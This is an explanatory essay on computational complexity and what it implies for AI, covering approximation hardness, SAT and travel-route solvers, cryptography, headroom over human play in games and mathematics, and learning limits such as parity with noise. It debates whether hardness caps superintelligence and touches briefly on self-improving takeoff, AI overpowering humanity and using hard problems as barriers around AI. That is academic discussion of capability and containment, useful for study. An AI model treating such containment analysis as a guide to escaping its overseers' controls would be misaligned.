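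Many complexity theorists doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. On 11 September 2026, Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on it, began to get messages about a rumour that OpenAI had a proof, and he thought the first was a joke (*As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). OpenAI published the proof on 6 October, with a Lean version that also proves the PCP theorem from scratch. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper nearly unreadable without help from AI. Her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also reports that OpenAI had proved the conjecture's main consequences directly, without going through unique games.

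One of those consequences settles how well fast methods can approximate Max-Cut. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had shown how to translate a unique game into a Max-Cut problem by replacing each point with a block of points. If some colouring obeys nearly all the rules, the new network has a cut with about 84.5 per cent of its links. If every colouring breaks nearly all of them, no cut has more than about 74.2 per cent. The same two numbers appear at 134° in the Goemans-Williamson method, and their ratio is again 0.878. A fast method with a better ratio could tell the two cases apart. By the Unique Games theorem, no fast method can do that unless P equals NP.

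In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every "constraint satisfaction problem", in which the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible, each condition involves a limited number of variables, and each variable has a limited number of values. Max-Cut, Max-3-SAT and many simple scheduling problems have this form. Raghavendra showed that one standard method, a relaxation with arrows followed by random rounding, achieves the best ratio that any fast method can. The inputs on which the relaxation overestimates most determine that ratio. For Max-Cut, the ring of five points gives 4/4.52, or about 0.884, and larger networks lower it to 0.878.

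Raghavendra's result originally assumed Khot's conjecture but now requires only P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, no intelligence, however great, could design a polynomial-time method that guarantees 88 per cent of the best cut in every network. A method from the 1990s already guarantees almost that much. But the limit applies only to guarantees that cover all networks, and restricting the networks can make a better guarantee possible.

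In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) studied networks where no point has more than d links. Their method works out which side each point's neighbours tend towards and shifts the point slightly the other way before making the random slice. Only points close to the slice change sides. This improves the ratio by at least a constant times 1/(d log d), so the guaranteed gain is largest when each point has few links. They developed their analysis of the method in a long interaction with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. They also proved that no fast method can gain much more than this when d is large, which refuted Raghavendra's conjecture that the gain could be about 1/√d.

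### Approximate inference

An agent that can't compute exact probabilities can try to estimate them by sampling. In the network from the previous section, where coins set the switches of a 3-SAT formula, a program can toss the coins 10,000 times and count how often all the clauses hold. Its estimate will nearly always be within 0.02 of the true probability.

Sampling fails when the agent has to take rare evidence into account. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability in a Bayesian network, given some evidence, to within any fixed error smaller than 1/2. A program that ignores the network and always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, which is almost the best guarantee available.

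Adding one extra coin shows why even approximate answers can be hard to compute. Suppose the agent learns that either all the clauses hold and the extra coin landed tails, or every coin, including the extra one, landed heads. If the clauses have no solution, the extra coin must be heads. If they have k solutions, the extra coin is heads in only one of k + 1 equally likely possibilities, so its probability of heads is at most 1/2. An estimate within 0.2 of the truth would distinguish these cases and so solve 3-SAT. Adding more coins pushes the probability in the solvable case towards zero, so a much cruder estimate would be enough.

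The difficulty of inference also depends on the kind of guarantee required. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers someone who knows the process that produces a signal but has no table of its probabilities. For example, a drug regulator might know how a trial works but see only its final result. Suppose a correct decision to approve or reject the drug is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 1. A regulator who ignores the result and tosses a coin gets 5.5 on average, or 55 per cent of the maximum.

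Liu proves, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, that no fast method can guarantee any fixed percentage above this after every possible result. This is true even if the trial has only two possible results, because one of them may be extremely hard to interpret. Doing well on average over the results is an easier goal, because it allows the regulator to do badly after a few unlikely ones. Under a stronger assumption, that is still hard if the number of possible results can grow exponentially.

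If the number of possible results is modest, the regulator can simulate many trials of a safe drug and many of an unsafe one, count how often each result appears, and use the counts to decide. If safe and unsafe drugs are equally common and there are 20 possible results, Liu's formula gives about 25,000 simulated trials for each kind of drug. With 99 per cent confidence, the resulting rule achieves at least 95 per cent of the best possible average payoff. Liu stresses that all the hardness results are for the worst case, and that many real processes have a structure that makes them easier to interpret.

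### What solvers achieve

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't determine how often a fast method fails. Average-case difficulty depends on where the inputs come from. Large random 3-SAT formulas, for instance, nearly always have a solution if they have fewer than about 4.2 clauses per variable, and almost never do if they have more than about 4.3. The formulas that take solvers longest for their size tend to be near that boundary.

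Most formulas that people need to solve are neither random nor the hardest possible. For example, an engineer can write a formula that has a solution only if a chip design can produce a wrong output. Most of the formula's switches affect only a few others, as the parts of the chip do. Modern solvers use this structure, and Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that they handle planning problems with millions of clauses.

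These solvers learn from failed guesses. Suppose a formula includes the clauses "a is off, or b is on", "b is off, or c is on" and "b is off, or c is off". If the solver guesses that a is on, the first clause forces b on, and the other two then require c to be both on and off. The solver traces the conflict back to b and adds a new clause, "b is off", which rules out half of all the settings. It then undoes the guesses that led to the conflict and continues searching. In a long search it may learn millions of clauses.

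The same method can fail on a small problem with an obvious answer. A formula can express the question of whether 51 pigeons fit into 50 holes with at most one in each. They do not, because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use, which combines clauses two at a time, needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows. A program that can count solves the problem immediately. An agent that recognized that the difficulty came from the method could use a different one.

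Travelling-salesman programs have been just as successful. William Cook and colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2022) puts the number of possible tours at roughly 3 followed by 211,761 zeros. Finding the shortest one took 250 years of computer time, according to the University of Waterloo, where Cook works. Smaller problems are much quicker. Cook's group found the shortest tour of 2,141 bars in Daejeon, South Korea, in 67 seconds on a desktop computer. They have also solved the problem for 81,998 bars across South Korea, a round trip of 178 days on foot.

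The programs can prove that a tour is the shortest without examining all the others by using a relaxation, a simpler problem with fewer rules. For six towns in two distant clusters of three, one relaxation is to choose the shortest set of roads that gives every town exactly two. The solution is two separate triangles. This is not a tour, but its length is a lower bound on the length of any tour, since every tour also gives each town two roads. The programs then add a rule that at least two roads must join the clusters, solve the problem again, and get a higher bound. They keep adding rules that every tour satisfies and the current solution violates. If the bound reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is the shortest.

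Larger problems have been solved only to within a small margin. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* challenge covers 1,904,711 populated places. *Solving TSPs* reports a tour of about 7.5 million kilometres by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest. Cook and Helsgaun came closer with a tour of 2,079,471 stars, which they proved to be at most 0.00074 per cent longer than the shortest.

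The general guarantee for such problems is that a tour will be at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. The programs prove much tighter bounds because each bound applies only to one particular map, which they have already searched. This is consistent with hardness theorems about approximation, which imply only that, for some maps, a fast program will fail to find either a good enough tour or a good enough bound.

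### Optiland

Fortnow argues from successes like these that the world is approaching "Optiland", where people get many of the benefits of P = NP without an algorithm that solves every problem in NP. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, a computer could learn by finding the smallest circuit that fits its data. Fortnow predicted in 2009 that this would make translation and image recognition easy. He observes that machine learning had delivered much of that by 2022, although it adjusts the weights of a very large network instead of finding the smallest circuit. It had also succeeded at chess and Go, where even P = NP might not have been enough, because finding a perfect move is probably harder than any problem in NP.

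The article also listed things that were still far off, including an AI that could take one of Fortnow's papers, fill in the details of the proofs and verify them. In November 2026 Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He now thinks "we are running out of examples" of practical problems, apart from codebreaking, that still need P = NP.

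Finding proofs is a good test of this argument because it is the kind of problem that P = NP would solve. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, so a practical algorithm for NP would find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. OpenAI's October release included solutions to 372 major open problems, but Fortnow notes elsewhere on Computational Complexity that its AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given. Some of the others may be false or have no short proof, but a practical algorithm for NP would have settled every one with a short proof or disproof, while a failed search by today's AI doesn't show whether one exists.

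The evidence for Optiland is also uneven. The tour of the world's towns has been proved close to optimal, but nobody knows how far a neural network that recognizes faces is from the best network of the same size. Fortnow's argument shows that machines have become very useful at problems that once seemed to need P = NP, but not that the machines are close to the best possible.

### Problems built to be hard

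Codes are the main exception to Fortnow's argument. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, because a code that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys is useless. They also need the person who creates a problem to know its solution. Multiplying two large random prime numbers meets the second requirement, because the person who chose the primes can publish the product and keep the factors secret. The security of the widely used RSA system depends on nearly all such products being hard to factor.

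Fortnow attributes the difference between ordinary problems and codebreaking to who chooses the input. Problems from nature or industry tend not to be the hardest of their kind, whereas cryptographers look for hard ones and test them for years. A machine that excels at designing chips and planning delivery routes may therefore make no progress in breaking a well-designed code.

However, no one has proved that any of these codes are hard to break, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several worlds we might live in. In "Heuristica", NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so codes fail even though P ≠ NP. Most researchers believe that we live in "Cryptomania", where people can exchange secret messages over open channels. Their main evidence is that many attempts to break the codes have failed, which was also the main evidence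 for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

Some newer codes have a firmer connection to worst-case hardness. They use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that anyone who could solve certain random lattice problems could also approximate other lattice problems in the worst case. If those worst cases are hard, so are nearly all the random ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) announced a new hardness result for approximating the closest vector problem, which is to find the grid point nearest to a given location. But Ajtai's argument relies on much looser approximations, which are probably too loose to be NP-hard, so even these codes depend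 on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

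## Whether computational hardness keeps machines near human level

Cryptographers use hard problems to keep secrets from every computer, however powerful. Some writers have argued that hard problems limit AI in much the same way. If most tasks that need intelligence are computationally hard, a machine with far more computing power than a person might still do only a little better. The essayist Gwern spells out this argument in eight steps in order to reject it:

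1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve these tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
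6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. Intelligent AIs will therefore have only small long-term consequences in total.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion would follow if every premise were true, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

### What the proponents wrote

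In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly designs a series of better and better successors. He points out that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still cannot model more than a few electrons exactly. Even the fastest approximate methods take about n² steps for a problem of size n. If designing intelligence were also an n² problem, he calculates, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a 19 per cent improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that intelligence levelled off at twice that of the first machine.

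Nathan Myhrvold, in *The Myth of The Innovation Menace* (2018), was more concerned with jobs. He expected lasting demand for people who work on mathematical problems, because some of these problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He noted that NASA employs far more programmers and mathematicians today than it did human "computers" in the 1960s. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, and machines have overtaken people at both.

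Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives computational complexity as one of six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Walsh writes that even exponential improvements in hardware cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. He concedes that many hardness results cover only the worst case and that AI researchers often get around them with heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work). But he expects that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems, even approximately.

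Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research lab, relies on hardness the most. In Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas computer scientists can prove theorems about hard problems, and those theorems apply to any solver. He suggests using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do, and expects AI to find itself limited by natural ones anyway, "just as we find ourselves". Adams overlooks the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, which mathematicians have proved several theorems about.

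None of the four goes as far as the eighth step. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and Myhrvold also thought people would one day build machines smarter than themselves. Naam's example begins with a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it and ends with one four times as intelligent, which may already be a superintelligence. If his argument is correct, there is a limit to how far such a machine could improve itself, but it doesn't follow that machines would stay near human level.

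### A limit on people too

The main difficulty is that computational hardness limits people too, as Adams remarks. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's argument that P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computation and plausibly human brains too, so the question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Aaronson adds that to overpower humanity, robots would need only better heuristics than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution, not a fast method for every problem in NP.

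Planning a long delivery round is an NP-hard problem, whether it is done by a dispatcher with a paper map or a program on a desktop computer. Neither can guarantee the shortest route on every possible map, but only the program can solve a problem as large as the tour of Daejeon's 2,141 bars.

The argument's third step assumes that people can already solve problems almost as large as any that can be solved. Its supporters would have to show that this is true. The assumption can be tested by checking what extra computing power would change.

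### What a million times more computing adds

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes six years. Suppose a machine can only just solve a problem of size 50 in the time available:

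| Steps needed for size n | Largest n now | Largest n with a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50 million |
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1.307ⁿ (the 2011 method for 3-SAT) | 50 | about 102 |
| 2ⁿ (exhaustive search) | 50 | about 70 |

A million is close to 2²⁰, so a millionfold increase adds only about 20 to the size of problem that exhaustive search can handle. For a method that takes n² steps, it multiplies the size by 1,000. "Slightly larger" is a reasonable description of only the last row.

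Even an extra 20 bits can be decisive. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that broke a message encrypted with DES, a US standard cipher with 56-bit keys, in 56 hours. A machine a million times faster would take a fifth of a second, or could break a cipher with 76-bit keys in 56 hours. But it would still need about 30 trillion years for a cipher with 128-bit keys. The extra 20 bits matter to people still using the old cipher but hardly matter to anyone who can choose a longer key, because each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user.

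In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a million times more computing lets an exhaustive search look about four half-moves further ahead. A program that skips branches that cannot affect its choice gains about eight half-moves, or four moves by each side. The extra depth can reveal a trap that the opponent can't see. But being able to search routes with 20 more towns makes no practical difference to a company planning 2,000 deliveries, since exhaustive search is hopeless either way.

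Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. Someone doing one step a second by hand could finish an n² calculation of size 5,600 in a year. A laptop using the same method at a billion steps a second could finish one of size 180 million in the same time, even though the difficulty grows at the same rate for both.

A specialized method can avoid a limit altogether. Sorting a billion items by comparing pairs can take about 30 billion comparisons. But if the items are exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how many times each mark occurs and write the marks out in order, without comparing any. People can also change the task. Gwern's example is warehouse robots, which may navigate worse than people but can follow barcodes on the floor.

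One of Naam's own examples, protein folding, shows how much a specialized method can achieve. He cited it as a problem that had stayed hard despite decades of growth in computing power. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had learned from known protein shapes, so it did not have to calculate the forces between all the atoms. It doesn't show how a protein folds, but it gives the final shape, which is what many biologists want.

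Resources need not stay fixed either. In Naam's calculation, the doubling is a ceiling only because each generation of machines has the same time and hardware. Under the same n² assumption, giving every generation ten times as much hardware makes the ceiling ten times as high. A post on Princeton University's CITP blog calls it "very plausible" that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. It gives an example in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence then rises only slightly faster than a straight line, but it still eventually passes any given level.

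### When small advantages become large ones

The fourth and fifth steps concern rewards and consequences, and complexity theory has no theorems about either. In a contest, a slightly better player may take nearly all of the reward. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, one of the best engines of 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo's expected score is 0.94 points a game, where a draw counts as half a point. If we treat this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

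Small advantages can also accumulate. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year for 50 years ends up with 59 per cent more than one who earns 7 per cent. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes may have a large advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in the industry are only a few per cent.

Gwern also compares species. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. If thinking were exhaustive search and each neuron did the same amount of work, that difference would let people solve problems only about seven elements larger. Yet people have reached the Moon and driven many other species to extinction. The comparison is loose, since language and accumulated culture account for much of what people can do. But it shows that steeply diminishing returns to brain size, if they exist, have not kept the effects of a larger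 brain small.

Some advantages stay small. A delivery route that is 0.05 per cent shorter saves about 0.05 per cent of the fuel, with no further benefit unless a rival is competing for the same customers. The fourth and fifth steps therefore hold for some tasks but not in general.

The seventh step assumes that many AIs matter no more than one, although companies can copy software. Training a champion Go player takes more than 15 years, and very few of the children who start become champions. Once a program has learned to play at that level, its owner can run it on as many computers as are available. Even machines no smarter than people could therefore have large effects if there were many of them.

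### Headroom in games

These replies show that computational hardness does not prevent machines from outperforming people, but they do not show how large the advantage could be. The best evidence on its size comes from games in which researchers know, or nearly know, what perfect play is.

In 2007, 18 years after starting the project, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had very little room to improve. He lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years of serious play. In a 1992 match against Schaeffer's program, he won four games, lost two and drew 33.

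Hiroki Takizawa showed in 2023 that Othello is also a draw with perfect play. But people were much further from perfection at this game. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of a match, although it did not play perfectly.

The hardness theorems cover boards of any size and do not show how well people play on the ordinary one. Taken alone, they would imply the opposite order, because perfect play in checkers, as in chess, is EXPTIME-complete, while perfect play in Othello is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

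In poker, researchers can measure the remaining error precisely. Michael Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They measured their program's exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it per hand, at just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets). A player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand. Someone who played the program 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be confident of having found any weakness in it.

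An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008. Researchers later found that a perfect opponent could win more than 0.2 big blinds a hand from Polaris. Programs therefore had room to reduce their exploitability more than 200-fold after they began to beat the best human players. Nobody has measured a professional's exploitability, because that would require knowing what the professional would do in every possible situation.

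For chess and Go, researchers can estimate only the minimum headroom above human play. The best chess engines now have ratings above 3,600, over 700 points higher than Carlsen's peak, although the comparison is approximate because engines and people have separate rating lists. From the normal starting position, top engines draw nearly all their games against one another, so organizers start their games from unbalanced openings. A perfect player might therefore rarely beat them from the normal start. But the engines could also share weaknesses that none of them can exploit and a perfect player could.

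Go professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them a head start of about three stones. In January 2018 a program called Fine Art gave a two-stone head start to Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, and won. Gwern cites a 2021 analysis that found each move by a professional lowers the player's chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points on average, as estimated by an AI. At that rate, a player who started with an even chance against an opponent who made no mistakes would lose all of it in about 42 moves, and each side often plays more than 100 moves in a game.

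### Headroom in expert judgement

Outside games, the best possible performance is usually unknown. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala examines research on human expertise for evidence of how much people could improve. He is responding to the argument that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much, because considering more possibilities takes exponentially more resources. Sotala agrees that prediction has limits, but argues that this does not mean people are close to them.

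He cites a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau divided professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, accountants and chess masters did well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and stockbrokers did badly. The main difference was feedback. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. In fields without such feedback, experienced people may do little better than beginners.

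People may therefore perform poorly at a task because the outcome is unpredictable, in which case no machine can do much better, or because they have had too little chance to learn. A parole officer may never find out what became of most of the people whose cases they decided, but a program could learn from the records of a million cases, if someone has kept them. There may be less to learn about stock prices, if markets are close to efficient. Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. His evidence makes this plausible but does not measure how much improvement is possible in any one profession.

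### Headroom in mathematics

Mathematics has more exact standards and provides a direct test of the argument from hardness. Finding proofs is NP-hard, so the first three steps of the argument imply that even the best machine should be able to prove only slightly more than people can.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examined the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often. It found that 32 of them were resolved in the second half of 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. AI systems, or people working with them, were central to this wave of results. Counterexamples, which fast searching might have found, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people had found over the past decade.

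Specialists had badly misjudged what was within reach. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Just over six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

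Some of the headroom seems to have been in connections that people had not made. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a technique from his work appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. He had already been surprised several times by how widely the technique applied, but he still had not expected it there.

Fortnow is also right to caution, on Computational Complexity, that the success rate of OpenAI's system was under 10 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at 372 problems out of 4,000. Of those 372, OpenAI counted 63 per cent as fully solved (about 6 per cent of the 4,000) and had proved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, so the figure probably depends a good deal on which problems the company chooses.

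A low success rate does not show that the system is near human level, because all 4,000 problems were open and people had solved none of them. It also reveals little about the maximum, since more computing might solve more of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Comparing machines with people on open problems also favours the machines, since these are the problems that people have failed to solve. A count of solutions leaves out other parts of mathematics, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

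One of the October results was itself a limit on computation. OpenAI's system proved that no program can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was true for whole numbers but had been unable to settle the case of fractions. Like people, the system cannot solve every such equation, but it proved a theorem about them that people had failed to prove.

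### Predicting particular abilities

Genewein and colleagues accept that complexity theory limits a superintelligence, but conclude that it is hard to tell from the known limits which abilities it could have. Their examples include curing ageing, simulating a complete human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate. A theorem could rule out such an ability only if it showed that the task is hard and that no good approximation exists. Even the theorems about approximation that followed from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture are not enough, because they concern the worst case. A biologist's treatment has to work in human bodies, which are only one of the many systems of chemical reactions that a mathematician could construct.

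Genewein and colleagues add that, for many problems, researchers may be able to learn how good an approximation that needs little computation can be only by finding one and running it. They therefore expect forecasts to rely mainly on measurement. Researchers already fit curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. These curves have often predicted the results of much larger models of the same family, though they have failed in some settings.

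## How fast any agent can learn and how far it can predict

Computational hardness limits what an agent can work out from the facts it has. The agent must also gather those facts, and computing cannot replace a missing observation, so some limits on learning would apply even to an agent that could compute anything instantly.

### How many observations an answer needs

Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has exactly one of 1,024 rare diseases, all equally likely, and that every test has four possible results. The best test splits the diseases into four equal groups, so one test leaves 256 of them, and further tests leave 64, 16, 4 and 1. Five tests are enough. Four are not, because they have only 256 possible combinations of results. In general, picking one hypothesis out of N takes at least

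log₂(N) / b

observations, where b is the number of bits that each observation carries. Here log₂(1,024) is 10 and a choice among four results carries 2 bits, which gives the minimum of 5.

The doctor needs more tests if the tests are sometimes wrong. A yes-or-no test that is always right provides at most 1 bit of information, but one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so the doctor would need at least about 19 of them to be confident of the diagnosis. A test whose result the doctor can already predict provides no information.

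An agent may need less evidence if it starts with a good prior. Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, comes with a guarantee about this. If a program of K bits produces a sequence without any element of chance, then, in the form given in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011),

Σ |1 − M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)| ≤ K ln 2, summed over every step t.

M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the method gave to the bit that came next, so each term measures how far that probability fell short of 1. For K = 1,000, these shortfalls add up to at most 693, even if the sequence never ends.

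The program that produces the sequence has a weight of 2^(−1000) by itself, so the method can never give the whole sequence a lower probability than that. This probability is the product of the probabilities the method gives to the individual bits. Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability below one half, the product falls by more than half, and that can happen fewer than 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors at "the order of the complexity" of the sequence.

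If chance is involved, even someone who knows the true probabilities will often mispredict the next bit. Solomonoff's theorem then limits how far the method's probabilities can be from the true ones. The expected sum of the squared differences is less than K ln 2 plus a constant. If K is 1,000 and we ignore the constant, the expected number of predictions in which the method's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 69,300.

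Neither bound shows when the errors will occur. A short program can print a trillion zeros and then switch to something else, and no predictor that has seen only the zeros could foresee the switch.

Learning theorists usually ask how many examples are enough to reach a stated accuracy, which they call the sample complexity. Take a spam filter that gives each of 1,000 words a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. In 1989 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a learner that must succeed 99 per cent of the time needs, in the worst case, at least

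(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples, where ε is the error rate it may have afterwards. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the available rules can classify in every possible combination. For this filter d is 1,001. An error rate of 1 per cent therefore takes at least 3,125 labelled messages, and 0.1 per cent takes at least 31,250.

The proof assumes one very common kind of message and 1,000 rare kinds, any of which could be spam. A learner that has not yet seen a particular rare kind can only guess whether it is spam, and a faster computer will not improve the guess. Real messages are easier to classify because spam about one miracle diet resembles spam about another, and a learner that expects such resemblances can learn from fewer examples.

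Small differences in probability take many observations to detect. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent reliability, takes about 27,000 tosses, and halving the difference quadruples that number. A superintelligence that saw only the tosses would need just as many. It might need none if it could also examine the coin under a microscope, because that would give it a different source of data.

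### When the data contain the answer but nobody can extract it

These bounds apply only to the number of observations an agent needs and leave out the computation required to interpret them. In a problem called learning parity with noise, that computation is nearly all of the difficulty.

A panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp. Some of the switches belong to a secret set, and the lamp lights when an odd number of the switches in that set are on. An observer repeatedly sees the switches in random positions, sees whether the lamp is lit, and tries to find the set. If the lamp always follows this rule, slightly more than 1,000 observations are enough. Each observation gives an equation, and a laptop can solve the equations in a fraction of a second with the elimination method taught in schools.

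Now suppose the lamp is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each observation carries at most 0.53 bits, so the observer needs at least about 1,900 observations. Slightly more than that are enough in principle, because only the true set will agree with about 90 per cent of them. But elimination no longer works, because a single wrong equation spoils the result, and a batch of 1,000 observations is free of errors only about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries. Testing every possible set instead would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests.

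Gradual improvement does not work either, because the observer cannot tell when a guess is close. A guess that is wrong about one switch agrees with the lamp half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about 500.

In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better method, which uses extra data to save time. When two observations have their first 125 switches in the same positions, whether the lamp changed between them depends only on the other 875 switches, so the pair acts as one observation of a smaller panel. Seven rounds of this leave 125 switches. Each combined observation then depends on 128 lamp readings, any of which may be wrong, so it is right only very slightly more than half the time, and the observer needs an enormous number of them. In this form the method takes about 3 × 10³⁸ observations to find a set that 2,000 would determine. Its running time is subexponential,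 as *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes, but far from polynomial.

Several old conjectures about hardness were overturned in the autumn of 2026, so the conjecture that parity with noise is hard needs checking too. In April, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) described the problem as widely conjectured to be hard even at an error rate of about 1/√n, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 switches. In September, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed the existence of a polynomial-time method as an open question. Cryptographers rely on no such method existing. They would like to show that typical cases are as hard as the worst ones, as Ajtai did for lattices. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this a central open question.

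Researchers have made a little progress on two closely related problems. In one, noisy k-XOR, each reading of the lamp depends on only k switches. Bangachev (2026) notes in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* that twice as many readings as switches are enough, in principle, to tell whether there is a secret set. With a million switches, three to a reading, and about one reading in 63,000 wrong, an earlier fast method needs 250 million readings and Bangachev's needs 16 million, ignoring constant factors, while 2 million are enough in principle. Bangachev used AI to find the connection to a 2009 paper on which the improvement relies.

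The other relative is learning with errors (LWE), which replaces odd and even with remainders after division by a larger number. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves it with barely more than n observations in 2^Θ(n / ln ln n) steps. If the constant in the Θ is 1, the exponent is about 0.52n when n is 1,000 and still about 0.18n when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

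At the end of November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Now It Can Be Told* that AI had found a much faster quantum method for versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. New encryption standards use these versions, but the method's constants appear to make it impractical even on a quantum computer. Aaronson wrote that the versions without this structure were "apparently still standing". Parity with noise also lacks this structure, and nobody had published a fast method for it by then.

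Machine learning has made some progress on small cases. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) designed simple neural networks that beat the standard methods on 26 switches with a lamp that was wrong 49.8 per cent of the time. One of those methods took 3.12 days on 64 processor cores. But a panel of 26 switches has only 67 million possible sets, so the obstacle was the noise, not the size of the search.

Most things people want to learn are easier than parity, because a partly correct rule already does better than chance. A learner that has noticed only that cats have pointed ears can use that to recognize some cats, and can improve from there. Parity with noise shows that low sample complexity does not guarantee fast learning, but it is a poor model of most data.

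### Three frames of a falling apple

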